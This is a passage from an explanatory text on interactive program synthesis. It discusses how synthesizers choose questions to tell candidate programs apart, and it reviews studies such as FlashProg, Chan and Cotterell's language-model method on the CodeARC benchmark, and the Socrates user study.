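When a user types rows in order for a task such as extracting surnames, the best response is to rule out inconsistent programs and then follow a good ranking. Suppose the ranking gives "last word" a probability of 36%, and gives 32% each to "everything after the first space" and "everything except the first name and initials". After "Bill Gates" → "Gates", a literal synthesizer returns the last word. A pragmatic one returns the third program instead, because no single row would have identified it. If the user typed that row only because it came first, the pragmatic choice lowers the chance of a right answer from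 36% to 32%. This loss is small, and she can correct the error with another example if she notices it.

The evidence from people also favours pragmatic reading more here than in the tile experiment. Participants needed fewer examples with a pragmatic synthesizer, both for regexes and for the grid patterns in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020). This is possibly because they gave examples only to instruct the synthesizer, whereas the teachers in the tile experiment also earned points for their own routes. Office users are in between, since they need the column filled in anyway. Pu and colleagues also simulated a user who picks correct examples at random, but reported that user's results only with the literal synthesizer. Results for such a careless user with a pragmatic synthesizer would matter most for Milli and Dragan's worry.

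### The price of robustness

Reading examples literally requires fewer assumptions about the user in programming by example than in robotics. A robot that reads demonstrations literally still has to assume something about how people pursue their goals, and *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a wrong assumption can cause serious errors. For instance, if a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, a robot that assumes she sees both will misjudge what she values. A synthesizer that reads input-output pairs literally only has to assume that the outputs are right. This supports the third premise of the argument from examples, that the learner need not use the fact that a person chose the examples.

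Reading examples literally requires more examples from the user, although a good ranking can reduce the number. Milli and Dragan suggest reducing this burden by helping people to teach, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to understand. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that the mismatch between how people teach and how robots learn is systematic rather than random, which suggests that people could learn to avoid it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a robot that tells its teacher what it has understood so far, so she can choose more informative examples. To decide what to tell her, the robot estimates what she believes about its knowledge, so it again needs a model of the teacher. A spreadsheet can avoid needing one by showing the current program's output in every row and letting the user look for mistakes.

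## Letting the machine choose the inputs

A user checking a long column still has to find the mistakes and decide which row to correct. A synthesizer can take over both jobs by picking a row itself and prompting her only for the output. The synthesizer then has no choice of hers to interpret, literally or pragmatically, so the third premise of the argument from examples is true by design.

### Questions that separate programs

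A useful question is about a distinguishing input, one for which the programs in the version space give different outputs. In the earlier surname task, three programs fit "Bill Gates" → "Gates": the last word, everything after the first space, and everything except the first name and initials. "Oege de Moor" is a distinguishing input because the first program gives "Moor" and the other two give "de Moor". If the user answers "de Moor", the machine can ask about "Kathleen S. Fisher", for which the remaining two programs give "S. Fisher" and "Fisher". Two questions are therefore always enough to choose among the three programs, whatever her reason for typing the first row.

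*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of question matters, using a language with only nine different programs, each of which takes two numbers, x and y. The table gives the programs' outputs for three possible questions.

| Program | x = 1, y = 2 | x = 2, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 2 | 0 |
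| y | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x if x ≥ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x if y ≥ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x if x ≤ 0, otherwise y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x if y ≤ 0, otherwise y | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The smaller of x and y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The larger of x and y | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the user wants the smaller of x and y. The first question leaves four programs, and the second leaves only the right one. But if the synthesizer always sets x to 0 and never makes y negative, no number of questions will distinguish the right program from one that always returns 0.

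A good rule is to pick the question whose least helpful answer would leave the fewest programs. The first question in the table leaves at most four, while the third could leave six. Applying the rule exactly is impractical even here, because with 32-bit numbers there are 9 × 2⁹⁶ combinations of program, question and answer to check. Ji and colleagues therefore apply it to a random sample of the remaining programs. In tests on 166 tasks, choosing questions at random took 38.5% more questions than their method in program repair and 13.9% more in text editing.

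### Two kinds of question

The theory of learning by asking goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which studies six kinds of question. Two matter most for programming by example. In a membership query, the learner asks whether an input belongs to the concept or, for a program, what its output should be on that input. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete answer, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample.

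Only membership queries take the choice of inputs away from the teacher, and this can greatly increase the number of questions needed. In the earlier task with 100 invoices and at most one fraud, the teacher can identify invoice 37 as fraudulent with a single example. A synthesizer that asks about one invoice at a time needs about 50 questions on average to find it, and 100 to establish that there is no fraud. With an equivalence query, the synthesizer can propose "none of them" and the teacher replies with invoice 37.

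In most tasks, however, a wrong proposal has many counterexamples, and the user chooses which one to give. A spreadsheet user who corrects a wrong row is in effect answering an equivalence query, so her choice of row could again be evidence of what she wants.

Membership queries also can't identify a concept with fewer examples than the best possible teacher would need for a literal learner, because by the time only one concept remains, the questions and answers form a teaching set for it. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, bring this kind of concept learning and several methods of program synthesis into one framework, and list the teaching dimension of classes of programs among the open problems.

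### Oracles that are not people

Whatever answers the questions is called an oracle, and it need not be a person. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined questions to an oracle with a constraint solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Their programs have no loops and consist of components from a given list. The basic procedure has three steps:

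1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two disagree.
3. Ask the oracle for the right output on that input, add it to the examples, and repeat.

If the solver shows that no second program fits the examples and behaves differently, all the programs that still fit do the same thing. The result is then correct only if the components can express the intended program. The same limitation kept FlashFill from learning the months.

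Jha and colleagues used their system to write programs that manipulate bits and to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. The obscured malware can be the oracle, since running it on an input produces the right output. It is a much easier oracle to work with than a person, who may get tired or misread a question.

### Asking about the user's own data

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) adapted the idea for people. Its system, FlashProg, extracts data from documents after the user highlights a few examples. It compares the highest-ranked program with up to ten alternatives and finds the first place in the document where the results differ. In a list of references, for instance, it asks whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", and the user can reject both.

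FlashProg had a second feature that described the program in English and let users replace parts of it. Mayer and colleagues compared the two features with a basic version in a study where 29 people each extracted data from three files. Both features reduced errors without a significant change in the time taken. The reduction in errors was statistically significant at the 5% level for the questions (p = 0.01) and just short of it for the descriptions (p = 0.06).

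When the features were available, 27 of the 29 participants opened the questions and only 13 opened the program descriptions. They rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for the descriptions. This preference surprised the researchers, since earlier users of such tools had asked to see the programs. The questions didn't make participants significantly more willing to trust the program on other files, which seems reasonable because every question was about the file in front of them.

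More than 50 other people quit the study before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually patient or skilled. The researchers also counted errors only at places they had chosen in advance.

### A language model as the prior

FlashProg's questions compare programs in a small hand-designed language. Chan and Cotterell extend the approach to Python, where a synthesizer cannot list all the programs that fit. With their language-model prior, a program is probable if the model is likely to write it when shown the initial examples. The procedure is as follows:

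1. Draw a sample of inputs, which was 64 in the main experiments. Have the language model write 64 programs and run each one on every input in the sample.
2. Put programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample into one group. This is necessary because no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs agree on every possible input.
3. Choose the input in the sample whose answer is expected to give the most information about which group is right, and ask the oracle for its output.
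4. Eliminate the programs that disagree with the answer. If too few are left, ask the language model for new ones that take all the answers into account, and weight them so that the original prior still applies.
5. Stop when one group has more than half of the remaining probability, and return any program from it.

The expected information in step 3 has a simple form. If p(y) is the total probability of the programs that output y for a given input, asking about that input is expected to provide

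−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

bits. Suppose the prior gives "last word" a probability of 36% and each of the other two surname programs 32%. "Bill Gates" provides no information because all three programs agree on it. "Kathleen S. Fisher" splits the probability 68 to 32 and provides 0.90 bits, while "Oege de Moor" splits it 64 to 36 and provides 0.94. The method would therefore ask about "Oege de Moor" first.

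### The limit on the number of questions

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions in terms of the information each answer is guaranteed to provide. An answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits if no possible output had a probability above 2^(−γ). "Oege de Moor" guarantees only 0.64 bits, because "de Moor" had a probability of 64%. If p is the prior probability of the group that contains the target, and p is at most 1/2, the number of questions is at most

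⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose every answer gives at least one bit of information and the target's group starts with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Each answer then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the probability of the target's group at least doubles. It is at least 1/2 after 19 answers and must be more than 1/2 after 20, so the method stops after at most 20 questions. If each answer guaranteed only half a bit, the limit would be 39.

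Under the earlier bound, a passive learner needs about 340 random examples for 95% confidence that a 20-bit program's error is at most 5%. Chan and Cotterell's method also needs about 340 inputs for that guarantee, but the computer runs the programs on them and the user answers at most 20 questions. With the 64 inputs in their experiments, the same calculation only limits the error to about 26%. A larger sample would lower this limit, but it would also split the programs into smaller groups, which can increase the number of questions.

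All of this assumes that the method stops on the right group. It returns a wrong one exactly when a group with a higher prior probability than the target group fits every answer. Answers only eliminate groups, so they never change the relative odds of the groups that remain. For example, if the prior gave "last word" a probability of 60%, the method would stop before asking anything, and a user who wanted "de Moor" would get "Moor". Asking until only one group was left would avoid this mistake but take more questions.

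### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, from beginners' exercises to competition problems. In the standard version, a language model receives ten examples and can choose the inputs for up to 20 more. It can also submit two programs to a tool that searches for counterexamples. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested in early 2025, solved 52.7% of the tasks. It solved 59.5% when it could also see the function's original name, such as "is_palindrome", so even a word or two provided information that the examples had not.

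The table compares Chan and Cotterell's method with a language model that chooses its own inputs and when to stop. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Initial examples | Solved by the model alone | Solved with the method | Average examples, alone | Average examples, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 1 | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
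| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 10 | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B with ten initial examples. The largest reduction in examples used was 10.5, for Qwen2.5-7B with one initial example. Two smaller Llama models also improved. The method achieved these gains without the two counterexample checks available to models working alone. But it made Ministral-8B less accurate in both settings, and with ten initial examples, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-32B used slightly more examples than without it.

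Choosing the most informative question contributed little to accuracy. When the method asked about random inputs from the sample instead, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for every model, and the average run needed at most 1.2 more examples. Every model did better with questions than without them. With no questions, returning a program from the largest initial group solved between 14% and 22% of the tasks.

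The main limit was the prior. With one initial example, between 34% and 63% of runs ended on a wrong program, depending on the model. In another 13% to 49%, the language model failed to write any program that fit the answers. The prior was also miscalibrated. The largest group was correct much less often than its probability implied, so the method often stopped too early. Chan and Cotterell note that the prior might be better calibrated for programs that people would find plausible, since the benchmark's functions may not be typical of those.

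All six models are small, and larger ones would presumably write the correct program more often. But in this method, good questions cannot make up for a poor prior, so the argument from examples depends even more on its second premise.

### What still comes from people

In CodeARC, a language model wrote the initial inputs and the hidden functions supplied the outputs, so no person chose any of the examples. A spreadsheet user would have to supply at least one output before the synthesizer had any information about what she wanted, but the synthesizer could pick the row for that output too, which would leave her no examples to choose.

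The synthesizer still needs a source of inputs to choose from. FlashProg uses the user's own document, which guarantees realistic questions but would not have helped Ben Zorn, because the slash-counting program and the one he wanted gave the same output on every row of his sheet. A synthesizer that could make up web addresses might have asked him about an address with six slashes for a page in another directory. To do this well, it would need information about what web addresses look like.

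Chan and Cotterell get such inputs by giving a language model the initial examples and having it write more of the same kind. In the main experiments, they gave it all ten initial examples even when they gave the synthesizer only one. When they gave both only that one example, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points for five of the six models, but fell from 34.2% to 28.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Human knowledge therefore enters through the pool of inputs as well as through a prior learned from human text.

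A method that asks only about inputs from a fixed pool can choose the wrong program even if every answer is right. *Choose, Don't Label* compares three earlier methods of this kind with a new one, Socrates, which describes a hypothetical input instead. With simulated users who never made a mistake, the earlier methods found the intended program for 76% to 86% of the tasks they were tried on, and Socrates found it for all 157. Most of the earlier methods' failures were programs that were right on every input in the pool but wrong on some inputs outside it.

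### Questions that people can answer

The most informative question may be one that real users are likely to get wrong. For Alice's face-blurring task, a crowded photograph would distinguish between many programs at once, but she would have to mark every face correctly. In the *Choose, Don't Label* user study, 18 computing students answered questions of this kind correctly 64.1% of the time. With Socrates, which offers a few possible answers to choose from, they were right 88.5% of the time. The difference was smaller for tables, the task closest to a spreadsheet, where they were right 86.7% of the time without Socrates and 93.8% with it. But choosing an answer took 61 seconds on average, compared with 99 seconds for typing out a table.

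If a synthesizer treats every answer as correct, one mistake permanently eliminates the intended program. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 64.1% of the time has an 11% chance of answering five questions correctly, and someone who is right 88.5% of the time has a 54% chance. Chan and Cotterell assume in their guarantees that the oracle is always right, and they leave unreliable users to later work.

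A synthesizer can therefore do better if it takes into account how hard a question is. Socrates does this by maximising

disambiguation power − λ × complexity.

Disambiguation power is the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would eliminate. Complexity is, for example, the number of conditions in the question, and λ sets its weight. In practice, Socrates chooses the situation first and then the possible answers, with a penalty for complexity at each step. This doesn't require a model of the user. The penalty is more like a prior that people find long questions difficult, and a designer could set it without data about any particular person.

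Another tradeoff for Socrates's accuracy is that it asks its questions in English. A language model, GPT-4o, translates them from logic, and the user has to understand descriptions such as "blonde, smiling, and *not* leftmost". The exchange therefore relies on words, even though she replies only by choosing between options. The synthesizer could still keep the language model separate from the part that chooses the question.

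The number of conditions is also a crude measure of difficulty. A question about a billing code can be much harder than one of the same length about a familiar name. A synthesizer could record how often a user contradicts herself on each kind of question and avoid the kinds she finds hard. That record would be a small model of the user, with risks similar to those of a model of the teacher, since she would probably also overlook wrong outputs on the rows where she gives wrong answers.

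A simpler option is to let her answer "not sure". The synthesizer can then move on to the next most informative question without predicting which ones she will find difficult. This wouldn't catch mistakes she makes confidently, such as missing a face in a crowd. To catch some of those, the synthesizer could include a few extra questions whose answers it can predict from her earlier answers, and check whether her responses match.
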